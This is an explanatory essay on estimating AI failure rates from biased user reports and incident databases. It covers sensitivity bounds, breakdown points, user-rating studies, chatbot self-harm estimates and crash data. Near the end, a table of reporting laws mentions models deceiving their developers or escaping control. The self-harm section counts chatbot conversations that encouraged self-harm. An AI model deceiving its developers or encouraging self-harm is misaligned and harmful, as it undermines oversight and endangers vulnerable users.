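Medical statisticians developed similar limits for a related problem, in which people who choose a treatment differ from people who don't. A 1990 review concluded that observational studies strongly supported the idea that dietary carotenoids reduce lung cancer. Four years later, a large randomised trial found 18% more lung cancer among men who took beta carotene. In *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap* (2017), Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya write that the most likely explanation is that people who took vitamins were healthier and better off in ways the earlier studies had not fully adjusted for.

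The first formal sensitivity analysis has been traced to a 1959 argument about smoking. Ronald Fisher had suggested that a genetic predisposition might lead people both to smoke and to get lung cancer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues calculated that, for this to explain the whole association, the predisposition would have to be nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. Few people thought any gene had such a strong effect, so the calculation strengthened the case against cigarettes.

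Paul Rosenbaum later turned this reasoning into a general method for matched studies. Under his model, applied to reports instead of treatments, if two conversations look the same on everything recorded, the odds that users report one are at most Γ times the odds that they report the other. The *marginal sensitivity model*, which Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006 and Zhao and colleagues develop, instead compares the odds of a report given the recorded features *and the outcome* with the odds given the recorded features alone. The two may differ by a factor of at most Λ in either direction. When Λ is 1, the data are missing at random, and when Λ is infinite, the model places no limit on how strongly reporting depends on the outcome.

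All these limits express the same idea, but their numbers are not interchangeable. With no recorded features, and the same reporting chance for every failure and for every non-failure, the two worlds need these values:

| | Low-failure world (0.3%) | High-failure world (3%) |
|---|---|---|
| Selection ratio | 499 | 49 |
| Rosenbaum's Γ | 830 | 50 |
| Marginal model's Λ | 333 | 21 |

Γ is larger than the selection ratio in the low-failure world because it compares odds rather than probabilities, and a 40% chance of a report corresponds to odds of 0.67. Λ is smaller than the selection ratio in both worlds because it compares failures with the average conversation, and failures make up more than half of user reports.

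The table also shows why an analyst shouldn't use a limit from medicine. Cornfield's argument worked because a factor of nine seemed too large to believe, but among user reports it would be surprisingly small, since failure is the main reason people complain. If the company assumed a ratio between 1 and 9, its range would be 14% to 60%, which excludes the true rate in both worlds.

Zhao and colleagues also show how to allow for sampling error. The analyst redraws the sample at random many times, recalculates both ends of the interval each time, and widens the interval based on the spread of the results. This matters if reviewers read only some of the reports. Suppose they read a random 100 and confirmed 60 failures. A standard 95% confidence interval for the share of failures among all 2,000 reports would run from 50% to 69%, and the range for ratios of 50 to 500 would grow from 0.30–2.9%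 to about 0.20–4.3%. Reading the other 1,900 reports would remove only this widening.

### The breakdown point

An analyst can also start with a conclusion and find the weakest assumptions that would support it, as Masten and Poirier (2017) do in *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers*. The result is a *breakdown point*, which *Assessing Sensitivity to Unconfoundedness* (2020) defines as the furthest an analyst can relax an assumption while the conclusion still holds. Beyond that point the conclusion may still be true, but the evidence no longer establishes it.

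Suppose the company wants to say that fewer than 1% of conversations fail. Under the most favourable assumption, users report every failure, so the failure rate is 0.12% and the selection ratio is about 1,250. If users report a smaller share of failures, the selection ratio falls and the failure rate rises. The failure rate reaches 1% when 1.5 / (k + 1.5) = 0.01, so the breakdown point is a selection ratio of 148.5. At that point, the month had 10,000 failures, and users reported 12% of them.

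A critic who wants to show that *more* than 1% of conversations fail would start from the opposite end. If users reported failures and non-failures equally often, the rate would be 60%, and the critic's claim survives until the ratio rises to the same 148.5. Stronger claims by the company need higher ratios:

| Claim | Selection ratio must be above | Users must report more than |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10% of conversations fail | 13.5 | 1.2% of failures |
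| Fewer than 3% fail | 48.5 | 4% |
| Fewer than 1% fail | 148.5 | 12% |
| Fewer than 0.3% fail | 498.5 | 40% |

Masten and Poirier extend this to two assumptions at once and call the resulting curve a *breakdown frontier*. The company's second assumption could be that its reviewers never mistake a good conversation for a failure. If they wrongly mark 20% of good conversations as failures, only half of the 2,000 reports are real failures, and the odds are 1 instead of 1.5. The claim of "fewer than 1%" then requires a ratio of only 99. At 30%, the required ratio is about 74. The frontier is the curve through these points. Readers who disagree about both the users and the reviewers can use it to see whether they also disagree about the conclusion.

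### Heckman's model gives one number

In the 1970s the economist James Heckman proposed a correction for selection that gives a single estimate instead of a range. His model has one equation for the outcome and another for whether the case enters the sample. Each equation has an error term for unrecorded factors, and the model assumes that the two terms follow a bivariate normal distribution, the two-variable version of the bell curve. The terms can be correlated, and the size of the correction depends on that correlation.

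Suppose each chatbot conversation has two hidden scores that jointly follow a bell curve, one for how badly the conversation went and one for how strongly the user feels like reporting it. The conversation counts as a failure if the first score passes a threshold, and the user reports it if the second passes another. The company's data then fit a failure rate of about 9% if the correlation between the scores is 0.5, and about 0.3% if it is 0.9. Even with the bell-curve assumption, the company can't determine the failure rate from these data without knowing the correlation.

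With a graded outcome such as wages, the assumed curve can supply the missing information. If selection has removed mostly low wages, the remaining wages will look lopsided, and the model estimates the correlation from that. A yes/no outcome has no such shape, so the company would need something that changes how often users report without changing how often the chatbot fails, such as a feedback button made more prominent for randomly chosen users. It could then see whether a smaller share of the extra reports contained failures.

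Comparing the two buttons would give useful evidence about people who can be nudged into reporting. But most users would report nothing with either button, and the model's estimate for them still comes from the bell curve. If the curve is wrong for those users, the single number is wrong too, and nobody could tell from the reports. A range based on a stated ratio is less satisfying, but it makes the assumption easier to see and dispute.

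### Is the limit only a guess?

These bounds depend on a limit that somebody has to choose. Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, object that both sensitivity analysis and worst-case bounds rely on ad hoc choices and can be too loose to use in practice. A limit that is too tight can do more damage than one that is too loose. Alpay and Alpay use their limit in a test that warns when selection looks too strong, and they show that understating it can make false warnings grow exponentially with the number of observations.

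A common reply is to use recorded factors as a benchmark. An analyst measures how strongly they affect selection and assumes that the unrecorded factors are no stronger, or perhaps twice as strong. In the example with long and short conversations, users reported 0.6% of long ones and 0.1% of short ones, so long ones were six times as likely to be reported. A limit of 6 on the selection ratio would imply that at least 20% of conversations fail, and a limit of 12 would imply at least 11%. Benchmarking makes sense when the unrecorded factors resemble the recorded ones. Here the unrecorded factor is the failure itself, and there is no reason to expect conversation length to affect reporting nearly as much as failure does.

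Liu and colleagues use outside data to estimate how badly a medical prediction model could perform on a whole population when its developers have data only from, say, one hospital. Their method combines the hospital's records with population averages and variances to calculate an upper limit on the model's error, so nobody has to pick a sensitivity limit. They found that this upper limit was close to the true error in simulated data and in real hospital records.

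But they assume that the hospital's records contain every factor behind selection, and that selection is unrelated to the outcome once those factors are taken into account. User reports violate the second assumption. The company needs an outside estimate of how often users report failures, and the most direct way to get one is to check a random sample of conversations.

The remaining reply is to publish the breakdown point and let readers decide. Masten and Poirier recommend giving it alongside the usual estimates. Readers still have to judge whether users report more than 12% of failures, but they don't have to estimate the exact reporting rate. Someone who believes the rate is 15% and someone who believes it is 40% can agree that the company's claim is true.

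Kline and Masten convert the breakdown point into a probability for randomised experiments. In an example with ten units, they calculate at least a 65% chance that random assignment would balance the two groups well enough to support the conclusion. They can do this because the experimenter knows the chance of every possible assignment. Users choose whether to press the report button, so the company can't attach a probability to 12% in this way. It can fairly comfortably defend the claim that fewer than 10% of conversations fail, since that requires users to report only 1.2% of failures. Defending the 1% claim would require evidence about its users that the reports don't contain.

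## User ratings and complaints about deployed models

Researchers have studied who reviews products for much longer than they have studied who rates chatbots. Product reviewers are unrepresentative in two ways. Most buyers already expected to like the product, and those with a very good or very bad experience are more likely to review it than those with a middling one. Ratings therefore cluster at the top of the scale, with a smaller group at the bottom and few in between.

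### Who rates and complains

Hotel guests are more motivated to post extreme and negative ratings, according to *Customer Motivation and Response Bias in Online Reviews* (2020), though less so when they know the posting process well. But *The Platform Matters* finds that dissatisfied TripAdvisor users post kinder ratings than they give in a survey. Chatbot users can also be lenient. In *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025), an automated interviewer questioned people about a chat they had just finished. Many gave the chatbot a perfect 5 when asked for a rating, but ratings based on the rest of the interview included a good number of 1s and 2s.

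For *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. They recruited people who had given feedback, so the survey can't show how common feedback is. Among these respondents, daily users were more likely to press the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, and people who had used AI tools before were more likely to write comments. Most people who wrote comments wanted to improve the system's performance. Raising a social or ethical concern was the least common motive, so written feedback probably under-represents biased or harmful answers compared with bugs.

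Users express more dissatisfaction in their chat messages than through rating buttons. Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the messages that Google's developers typed to their coding assistant. The model labeled 7% of turns negative and 1% positive, together about 13 times the share that received a thumbs rating. Two researchers checked a sample and agreed with 85% of the negative labels. But the method can't cover the third of conversations in which the developer sent only one message, because there is no reaction to classify. In those conversations, it can't distinguish a developer who gave up after a bad answer from one who left with a good answer.

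These figures show how hard it is to guess a selection ratio. Suppose every negative message followed a bad answer and every positive one followed a good answer. If 90% of answers were good, the developers reacted to 70% of the bad answers and 1.1% of the good ones, a ratio of 63. If 70% were good, the ratio was 16.

### Estimating quality with assumed response rates

Morandi and Viswanathan also tested models that assume rough response rates for satisfied and dissatisfied users, in the same simulation that showed the limits of reweighting by topic. The simulation's answers came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with about 64,000 prompts and four language-model answers to each. Software grouped the prompts by meaning, so each topic contained good and bad answers to the same requests.

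Within each topic, satisfied users had a randomly chosen chance of between 2% and 12% of rating an answer. For dissatisfied users, the simulation multiplied that chance by a random factor with a maximum of 1, 3, 10 or 30. Simulated users always pressed the correct thumb. The plain average of their ratings missed the true share of good answers by 2.5, 18, 36 and 43 percentage points respectively. (The paper's abstract gives the range as 25 to 43, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point.)

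Morandi and Viswanathan compared five Bayesian models with this average and with reweighting by topic. A Bayesian model starts from a *prior*, a description of how plausible different values are before the analyst sees the data, and updates it using the data. The table shows the results for a maximum factor of 10, when 62% of answers were actually good.

| Method | Assumption about response rates | Estimated share of good answers |
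|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Everyone responds equally often | 26% |
| Reweighting by topic | Rates differ only by topic | 38% |
| Basic | Rates differ only by topic, with information pooled across topics | 36% |
| Corrected-Global | One rate for satisfied users and one for dissatisfied users, with quality the same on every topic | 37% |
| Enhanced | The same two rates, with quality varying by topic | 85% |
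| Hierarchical-Sentiment | Both rates vary by topic, with weak priors | 30% |
| Hierarchical-Informed | Both rates vary by topic, with informative priors | 55% |

The first four Bayesian models missed the true share by 22 to 33 points. Hierarchical-Informed missed by 8 points in this setting and by 4 to 13 across all four. Under its priors, satisfied users rate about 7% of answers, and dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to respond. The priors don't directly specify how many answers are good.

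Even so, the priors largely determine the answer. Morandi and Viswanathan give the example of a company whose users give a thumbs-up to 5% of answers and a thumbs-down to 10%. Every row of this table fits those counts exactly:

| Share of good answers | Satisfied users who respond | Dissatisfied users who respond | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16.7% | 14.3% | 0.9 |
| 50% | 10% | 20% | 2 |
| 80% | 6.3% | 50% | 8 |

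Morandi and Viswanathan suggest setting the priors by assuming that half the answers are good, which gives a 10% response rate and a ratio of 2. If the company then uses these values to estimate quality, it will find that half the answers are good. If it had assumed 80%, it would have found 80%. Morandi and Viswanathan deny that this is circular, because their priors are wide enough to allow for any quality between 30% and 70%. The wide priors make the model less overconfident, but the company still can't tell where in that range its product lies, and a good product could well be above it.

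The simulation also favoured the informed model, because the prior for satisfied users' response rate was centred on 7%, the middle of the simulation's range of 2% to 12%. When satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to respond, the model's assumed ratio of 2.5 was wrong, and its estimate missed by 12.5 points, compared with 2.5 for the plain average. The model's 95% intervals contained the true share in all 50 repeat simulations, but they were typically 40 points wide. The repeats drew response rates from the same ranges, so they did not test the model with badly wrong priors.

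Morandi and Viswanathan warn against choosing a model by how well it fits the ratings, and they recommend checking the result against conversations that people have judged. On a standard test of predictive fit, the Basic and Hierarchical-Informed models were almost tied, although one estimated that 36% of answers were good and the other estimated 55%.

### Using a language model's scores

Chen and colleagues use the transcripts of conversations that customers didn't rate. A language model scores every conversation, and the rated ones show how the model's scores relate to customers' ratings. The key assumption is that, among conversations with the same true rating and the same recorded features, the score is unrelated to whether the customer rated the conversation. They call such a score a *weak shadow variable*. The score can be inaccurate because the rated conversations reveal its errors.

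The company with a million conversations could use this method to estimate its failure rate. Suppose a language model flags 960 of the 1,200 reported failures and 80 of the 800 reported non-failures. Under the assumption, it also flags 80% of unreported failures and 10% of unreported non-failures. Let w₁ be the number of unreported failures for every reported one, and w₀ the equivalent for non-failures. Then

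960w₁ + 80w₀ = unreported conversations that the model flags

240w₁ + 720w₀ = unreported conversations that it does not flag

In the low-failure world, the model flags 101,060 unreported conversations, and the equations give 1,800 unreported failures. In the high-failure world, it flags 119,960, and the equations give 28,800. The two worlds can therefore be distinguished using the model's scores, which was not possible from the reports alone.

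A five-point rating has five unknowns, one for each rating, and a yes/no score still provides only two equations. Many solutions then fit, so Chen and colleagues calculate the lowest and highest average rating among them. They use a pair of *linear programs*, a standard way to minimise or maximise a weighted sum when the unknowns must satisfy linear conditions:

minimise or maximise Σ y · α(y) · (1 + w(y)), summing over ratings y

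subject to Σ α(f, y) · w(y) = β(f) for every score f, and w(y) ≥ 0

Here α(f, y) is the share of all conversations that customers rated y and the model scored f, and α(y) is its total over all scores. β(f) is the share that customers left unrated and the model scored f. Among conversations with true rating y, the unknown w(y) is the number of unrated ones for every rated one. Without the scores, the only equation requires the unrated conversations to add up to the right total, and the programs give the worst-case bounds. Scores that were pure noise would satisfy the assumption but leave those bounds unchanged.

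Chen and colleagues tested the method on 3,300 dialogues between customers of the Chinese retailer JD.com and automated customer-service systems. Human annotators had rated every dialogue from 1 to 5, with an average of 3.7. Because no ratings were missing, the researchers used language models to simulate which customers would leave one. For each dialogue, a model played a randomly chosen persona and estimated how likely that person was to leave a rating. Three other language-model setups then scored the dialogues using 12 different prompts.

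The scores narrowed the range for the mean rating from an average of 2.05 points to 0.23, or by about 89%. The midpoint of the range was typically 0.06 points from the true average. Prompts that asked for a yes/no answer on whether the customer's problem had been resolved gave the narrowest ranges, averaging 0.16 points.

A chatbot company would probably get a less impressive result. The worst-case width of 2.05 on a five-point scale implies that about half the simulated customers left a rating, whereas users reported 0.2% of the company's conversations. The simulation also assigned personas at random, so a customer's temperament could affect whether they left a rating but not what they had typed. Real customers with short tempers may write angrier messages and also complain more often, which would violate the method's assumptions.

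### When frustration affects both the score and the complaint

Suppose we are in the high-failure world, with 30,000 failures, and users are visibly frustrated in 6,000 of them. Frustrated users report 16% of the failures they encounter and calm users report 1%, which again gives 1,200 reported failures. Because the frustration is visible in the transcripts, the language model flags 90% of failures with a frustrated user but only 40% of those with a calm one.

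The model flags 80% of reported failures, which come mostly from frustrated users, but only 49% of unreported failures, which come mostly from calm users. If the company assumes the model flags 80% of both, it estimates a failure rate of 1.7% instead of 3%.

Frustration can also affect false alarms, because some users get angry at good answers. Suppose the model wrongly flags 10% of reported non-failures but only 9% of unreported ones. The company's estimate then falls to 0.33%, close to the rate in the low-failure world. One percentage point matters this much because it changes the number of false alarms among the 969,200 unreported non-failures by almost 10,000.

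Failures that are hard to notice cause a similar problem. If neither the user nor the language model notices a subtle bug in code, it never appears in the reports, and the model looks better at catching failures than it is.

Chen and colleagues provide a sensitivity analysis for such cases. They start with the number of unrated conversations for every rated one at each true rating, and let this number vary with the score by up to a factor of e^ρ in either direction. When ρ is 0, the original assumption holds. As ρ grows, the range can only widen, and linear programs can still calculate it. For the company, with both distortions present, the results are:

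| Allowed factor | ρ | Possible failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.33% |
| 1.25 | 0.22 | 0.12% to 3.3% |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.12% to 9.5% |
| 2.6 | 0.96 | 0.12% to 14% |

The real departure in this example is a factor of just under 2.6, so the company would need to allow for the last row. That row's upper limit of 14% is far below the worst-case limit of 99.92%, so the scores are still useful. But the company would not know the right factor without information about the unreported failures. Chen and colleagues could measure the departures in their simulation. Among dialogues with the same true rating, the average chance of a response differed between scores by less than 4.5 percentage points for every prompt. Even so, a statistical test rejected the assumption in about a quarter of the prompt-model combinations.

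The company can reduce the problem through the design of the score. Chen and colleagues recommend asking the language model to act as a neutral auditor and judge whether the customer's problem was solved, without using their personal history. They suggest recording information about the customer as a separate feature. The company could have the model rate each user's frustration separately and analyse frustrated and calm users as two groups. In the example, this would correct the error in the share of failures flagged, because the model flags reported and unreported failures equally often within each group.

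Morandi and Viswanathan need to know roughly how often people respond, while Chen and colleagues need to assume that, among conversations with the same true outcome, the score is unrelated to whether the user responds. Chen and colleagues' assumption is easier to defend, because a company can change the scoring prompt but has little control over its users. The data can also sometimes contradict it. If the model flagged fewer than 10% of the unreported conversations, the equations would require a negative number of failures, which chance variation alone could not explain. But the assumption could still be false even if the equations have a sensible solution.

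### When developers checked the complaints

In early 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had got worse. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company began investigating in early March but found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. At first, it did not reproduce the problems in its employees' use or in its tests.

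By late April, Anthropic had traced the complaints to three changes. On March 4, it had reduced the agent's default reasoning effort. On March 26, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. On April 16, it added an instruction to keep answers short. Weeks of testing had found no loss of quality from this instruction, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

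The users were right that something had gone wrong, and Anthropic's measurements had missed it, partly because many employees were not using the same version as the public. An internal experiment had also made the bug harder to reproduce. A company that used its employees' failure rate to estimate the public's would have made the same mistake. Anthropic's account does not estimate the share of sessions affected.

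OpenAI investigated a similar wave of complaints about its coding agent, Codex, and found less to explain them. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the Codex team found several small problems but no single large one that would explain a steady decline. One bug made the agent switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. That could still mean up to 2,500 affected sessions per million, enough to produce many complaints.

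Codex users also complained that tasks were taking longer, although OpenAI's measurements showed faster responses. When the team examined some of the reported sessions, it found the agent retrying tasks with longer and longer time limits. An agent can respond faster at each step and still take longer to finish, so both the complaints and the measurements could have been accurate.

Complaints can also lead a developer to something it can count. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking its answers for verbal tics. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175%. The company later found that a "Nerdy" personality setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, a rate about 78 times that of other responses. OpenAI could calculate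 this because it could search for the word even in responses that no one had complained about. A keyword search can't identify false answers in the same way, so someone has to judge whether an answer is false.

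## Incident databases

A company can check complaints against its own logs, but outsiders rarely can, so they turn to public databases of AI incidents. These databases often give useful detail about what went wrong, but they cover only publicised harms and leave out uses that went well.

### How entries get in

The AI Incident Database relies on people sending in reports. By its own account, a research assistant assembled most of the original collection by searching Google for terms taken from an existing list of links and reading the promising results on the first three pages. Anyone can now submit a report, but few people do. When Mengesha and colleagues checked, 123 named contributors had made 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions, and most of those who described their methods sent in articles they came across. The contents therefore depend heavily on what about 120 people read. Human editors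 decide which submissions describe a new incident, and they had accepted 1,460 at the time of that check.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is automated and had about 19,700 entries in early December 2026. According to the OECD's methodology, a news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and passes on about 1,000 events that involve AI. Language models then pick out around 30 a day as either incidents, which caused harm, or hazards, which plausibly could. Recent hazards included the test of an Indian attack drone and an investor's warning that AI could cause human extinction, neither of which is a failure of a system in use.

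The third large collection is the AIAAIC Repository, which covers incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation. It began in 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, according to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository* page. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) describes it as manually curated. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, quote its definition of an incident, which begins "a sudden known or unknown event that becomes public". The definition excludes even serious harms if they build up slowly or stay private.

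Editors also deliberately leave out most ordinary failures. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. A wrong answer that nobody relies on usually doesn't count, and neither does an outage that only annoys people. A chatbot could get a tenth of its answers wrong without producing a single entry. Because the database records harms, even a complete one would omit most of the failures needed to calculate a failure rate.

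### Which harms the databases favour

Most entries start as news stories, so the databases reflect what journalists choose to cover. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) finds that news outlets emphasise socioeconomic and environmental risks and pay less attention to risks from people's interactions with AI. Atherton and McGregor expect their database to over-represent wealthy countries and to under-represent harms inside private organisations and harms that look like routine administration. They warn researchers not to treat a lack of records as evidence that a country or sector has no incidents.

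*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* covers 1,331 incidents involving children, with 1,143 from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. Its findings therefore mostly reflect what the OECD monitor's automated news filter picks up. Sexualisation (316 incidents) and sexual exploitation (131) made up a third of the total, while addiction or compulsive use accounted for only 79. The researchers caution that this ranking shows only what surfaces in public reporting. Every case reached them through a journalist, litigant, regulator or other third party rather than through a child's own account.

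The ranking could easily be the wrong way round. If a case of sexualisation were 20 times as likely to enter a database as a case of compulsive use, compulsive use would actually be five times as common. Nobody knows the real ratio, but 20 seems plausible because sexualisation leaves images that police can seize, while a teenager's compulsive use can look like ordinary phone use.

### One entry can mean one event or thousands

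Editors also have to decide where one incident ends and another begins. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor could record the scandal as one incident or as a separate incident for each family. A flaw in a popular chatbot poses the same problem because it can recur with thousands of users. The database's editors proposed calling repeats "variants" when they share a system, a cause and a type of harm. Atherton and McGregor allow one entry for a whole coordinated campaign, such as a disinformation operation, and another for any event within it that is worth finding separately.

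The OECD monitor tends to split events instead. According to the OECD, articles that appear more than four days after an event are likely to become a new entry, so a death may be listed again when the family sues months later. Reactions can also get their own entries. In early December 2026, the monitor had one entry about OpenAI's and Anthropic's models finding weaknesses in online encryption, and another about a $10 million fund that the cryptocurrency exchange Binance had launched in response to such threats. Combining databases creates more duplicates. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) pools 9,705 entries from all three and acknowledges that some events appear in more than one database.

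Mengesha and colleagues ran into both problems when they searched for self-harm cases involving chatbots. The AI Incident Database had 12 matching entries for 2025, which a language model estimated to represent between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Almost all of those harms came from two entries, one based on an OpenAI statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts and the other on a survey of harmful chatbot personas. The OECD monitor had 77 matching entries for the same year. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, three individual cases were left.

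### The exposure problem

Suppose an analyst has removed every duplicate and settled on 100 recorded incidents. That number is still the product of three quantities, which Mengesha and colleagues set out to separate:

recorded incidents = exposure × harms per use × share of harms recorded

*Exposure* is the number of uses in which the harm could have occurred. If each harm has a 1% chance of being recorded, a system that causes harm in 1% of a million uses will produce about 100 recorded incidents. A system that causes harm in 0.001% of a billion uses will also produce about 100, though its rate of harm per use is a thousand times lower.

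Lists of companies by incident count are a poor guide to product safety, partly because widely used products have more chances to cause incidents. According to *Whose Risks Count?*, OpenAI has more recorded incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet. But ChatGPT had around 850 million weekly users in December 2025, so OpenAI could rank near the top even if its products were safer than most.

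In many fields, there is no agreement on what counts as one use of AI. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) discusses hospitals, where the unit could be each output of an AI model, each decision in which a clinician responds to an output, or each patient encounter in which an AI system is active. Suppose a hospital has 10 harmful events in 1,000 such encounters, involving 3,000 decisions and 200,000 outputs. The rate is 1% per encounter, 0.33% per decision or 0.005% per output. Hospitals could record the decisions, but most don't.

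Mengesha and colleagues begin with a precise question that names who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. They then estimate total harm and exposure in two successive periods, usually years, and grade each estimate by its evidence:

| Tier | Where the estimate comes from | When the analyst uses it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct measurement, such as vehicle crash filings | An authoritative source covers the harm or the exposure |
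| 2 | Several partial sources combined | No single source is complete |
| 3 | A plausible range from experts | Public figures can't support even a rough estimate |
| 4 | No estimate | The experts' range spans more than a factor of 100, or they can't agree |

The weaker of the harm and exposure estimates determines confidence in the result. A problem is "escalating" if exposure and harm per use are both rising, "mitigating" if exposure is rising but harm per use is falling, "concentrating" if exposure is falling but harm per use is rising, and "receding" if both are falling.

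This method usefully allows researchers to abstain when they have too little evidence. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify deepfake scams or AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms because too little is known about the attempts. Counting incidents in a news database would have produced a number for both despite this gap.

### Self-harm conversations with chatbots

The researchers' main case study concerns Americans who seek support from chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They found a few cases in the databases but estimated that the chatbots had failed in millions of conversations.

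| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual cases in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 6 |
| Individual cases in the OECD monitor | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated conversations in which users sought support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations in which the chatbot failed | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Estimated share that failed | 60% | 33% |

Most of the recorded cases involve someone who died or was hurt, while the estimates count any conversation in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. Most such conversations presumably didn't end in injury. They were also private, so no journalist could have reported them. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that the databases miss all but one failure in a million.

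To make their estimates, Mengesha and colleagues took ChatGPT's worldwide weekly users, assumed that 18% were American, and scaled up by ChatGPT's share of web traffic to cover other chatbots. This gave 34 million weekly American users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They then applied OpenAI's October 2025 statement that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. For 2024, an average of about 52 million weekly users gives 78,000 such conversations a week, or about 4 million in the year. Based on OpenAI's test results, they assumed that chatbots failed in 60% of these conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

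The failure percentages are the weakest part of the estimates. OpenAI measured them on "challenging" conversations about self-harm and suicide, and a model that fails 60% of hard cases may handle easier ones well. If only one conversation in ten was that hard and chatbots failed in none of the others, the totals would be 240,000 and 400,000. Mengesha and colleagues allow for their harm estimates being wrong by a factor of two in either direction, which is far too narrow a range to cover this possibility. The percentages are also approximate because OpenAI published some results only as charts or relative changes.

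The 0.15% figure counts users rather than conversations, so the totals would triple if each of those users had three such conversations a week. It covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, so it leaves out people who seek help with less explicit thoughts. It also dates from October 2025, but the researchers apply it to every month back to January 2024. If the true share in 2024 was half as large, chatbots failed in 1.2 million conversations that year, and the total more than tripled in 2025.

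The problems with the 0.15% figure don't affect the estimated failure share, because both the failures and the exposure are multiplied by it, so it cancels out. The estimated fall from 60% to 33% is based almost entirely on OpenAI's tests of its own models. Mengesha and colleagues assume that other companies' chatbots improved just as much, although those chatbots had up to 40% of the market by late 2025 and include companion apps popular with teenagers. If the others had not improved at all, the 2025 total would be about 5 million and the failure share a little over 40%, still well below 60%.

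So the direction is fairly believable, but the figures in the millions are much less so. The researchers classify the problem as "mitigating" with medium confidence. Their simulation of the uncertainty gave that label a weight of 58.6%, compared with 9.8% for "escalating" and 31.6% for no classification. Even these weights are rough, because the simulation draws its harm and exposure figures independently although both depend on the same estimates of users.

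Annual totals also don't show how failures changed during 2025. On the paper's assumptions, the number of failing conversations rose from about 130,000 in January 2024 to more than 600,000 in July 2025, then fell back to about 130,000 in December as OpenAI's newer models replaced older ones. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't detect a spike and reversal within a period, and the 1.7-fold rise in harm doesn't show this one.

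The databases contributed almost nothing to these estimates. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the recorded cases rose too, but their own procedure for database searches requires abstaining when either year has fewer than three matching entries, and the AI Incident Database had two for 2024. The entries also include safety tests and allegations that no court has settled, so the recorded cases are not quite the "hard lower bound" on harm that the paper calls them.

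### Vehicle crashes, where somebody counts the miles

Self-driving cars are the one area of AI where Santoro thinks the denominator problem largely doesn't exist. Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report certain crashes in which automated driving was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. Companies also publish the distances their cars drive. Mengesha and colleagues combine the two:

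| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported incidents | 537 | 1,021 |
| Estimated miles | 57 million | 187 million |
| Incidents per million miles | 9.4 | 5.4 |

A headline could truthfully have announced that robot-car crashes had nearly doubled. Per mile, they fell by about 40%.

Even here, the mileage is partly estimated. The industry's latest mileage total ended in May 2025, so the researchers extended it using figures from Waymo, the largest operator. They assumed that Waymo drives 58.5% of the industry's miles, the average of its 49% share of known miles and its 68% share of crash reports. But Waymo's share of crashes matches its share of miles only if every company crashes equally often per mile, which is something a regulator would want to find out. The 2025 rate would be about 4.4 incidents per million miles with a 49% share and about 7.5 with a 68% share. Both are below the earlier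 rate of 9.4, so the rate improved under either assumption.

Comparing these rates with those of human drivers is harder because a company has to report a crash that meets the criteria, while a driver who dents a bumper in a car park may tell nobody. Suppose human drivers in the same places had 8 comparable crashes per million miles, but only half of them reached official records. The recorded human rate would be 4, so automated cars would look worse at 5.4 even though they crashed about a third less often. The bias is probably largest for minor property damage, which makes up most of the automated-vehicle reports.

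An analyst can reduce the bias from unreported crashes by comparing only crashes that are hard to hide, such as those that kill someone or set off an airbag. These are rarer, so the comparison needs data from many more miles. The analyst also has to match the types of road, because the risk of crashing per million miles is different in city traffic than on motorways.

### What legal duties to report change

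Vehicle crash rules show that a legal duty to report can produce better data. Newer AI laws also require reports, but of much rarer events. The table is based on summaries by Sidhu and colleagues and Mengesha and colleagues.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems, and providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment |
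| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model's weights or from loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers of frontier models | The same events as in California |

These laws should raise the selection probability for the events they cover, because companies are now legally required to report them. They do little for events below the reporting threshold. Most of the self-harm conversations would not qualify under any of these laws, and even a suicide linked to a chatbot would probably fall outside California's definition unless the developer had lost control of the model.

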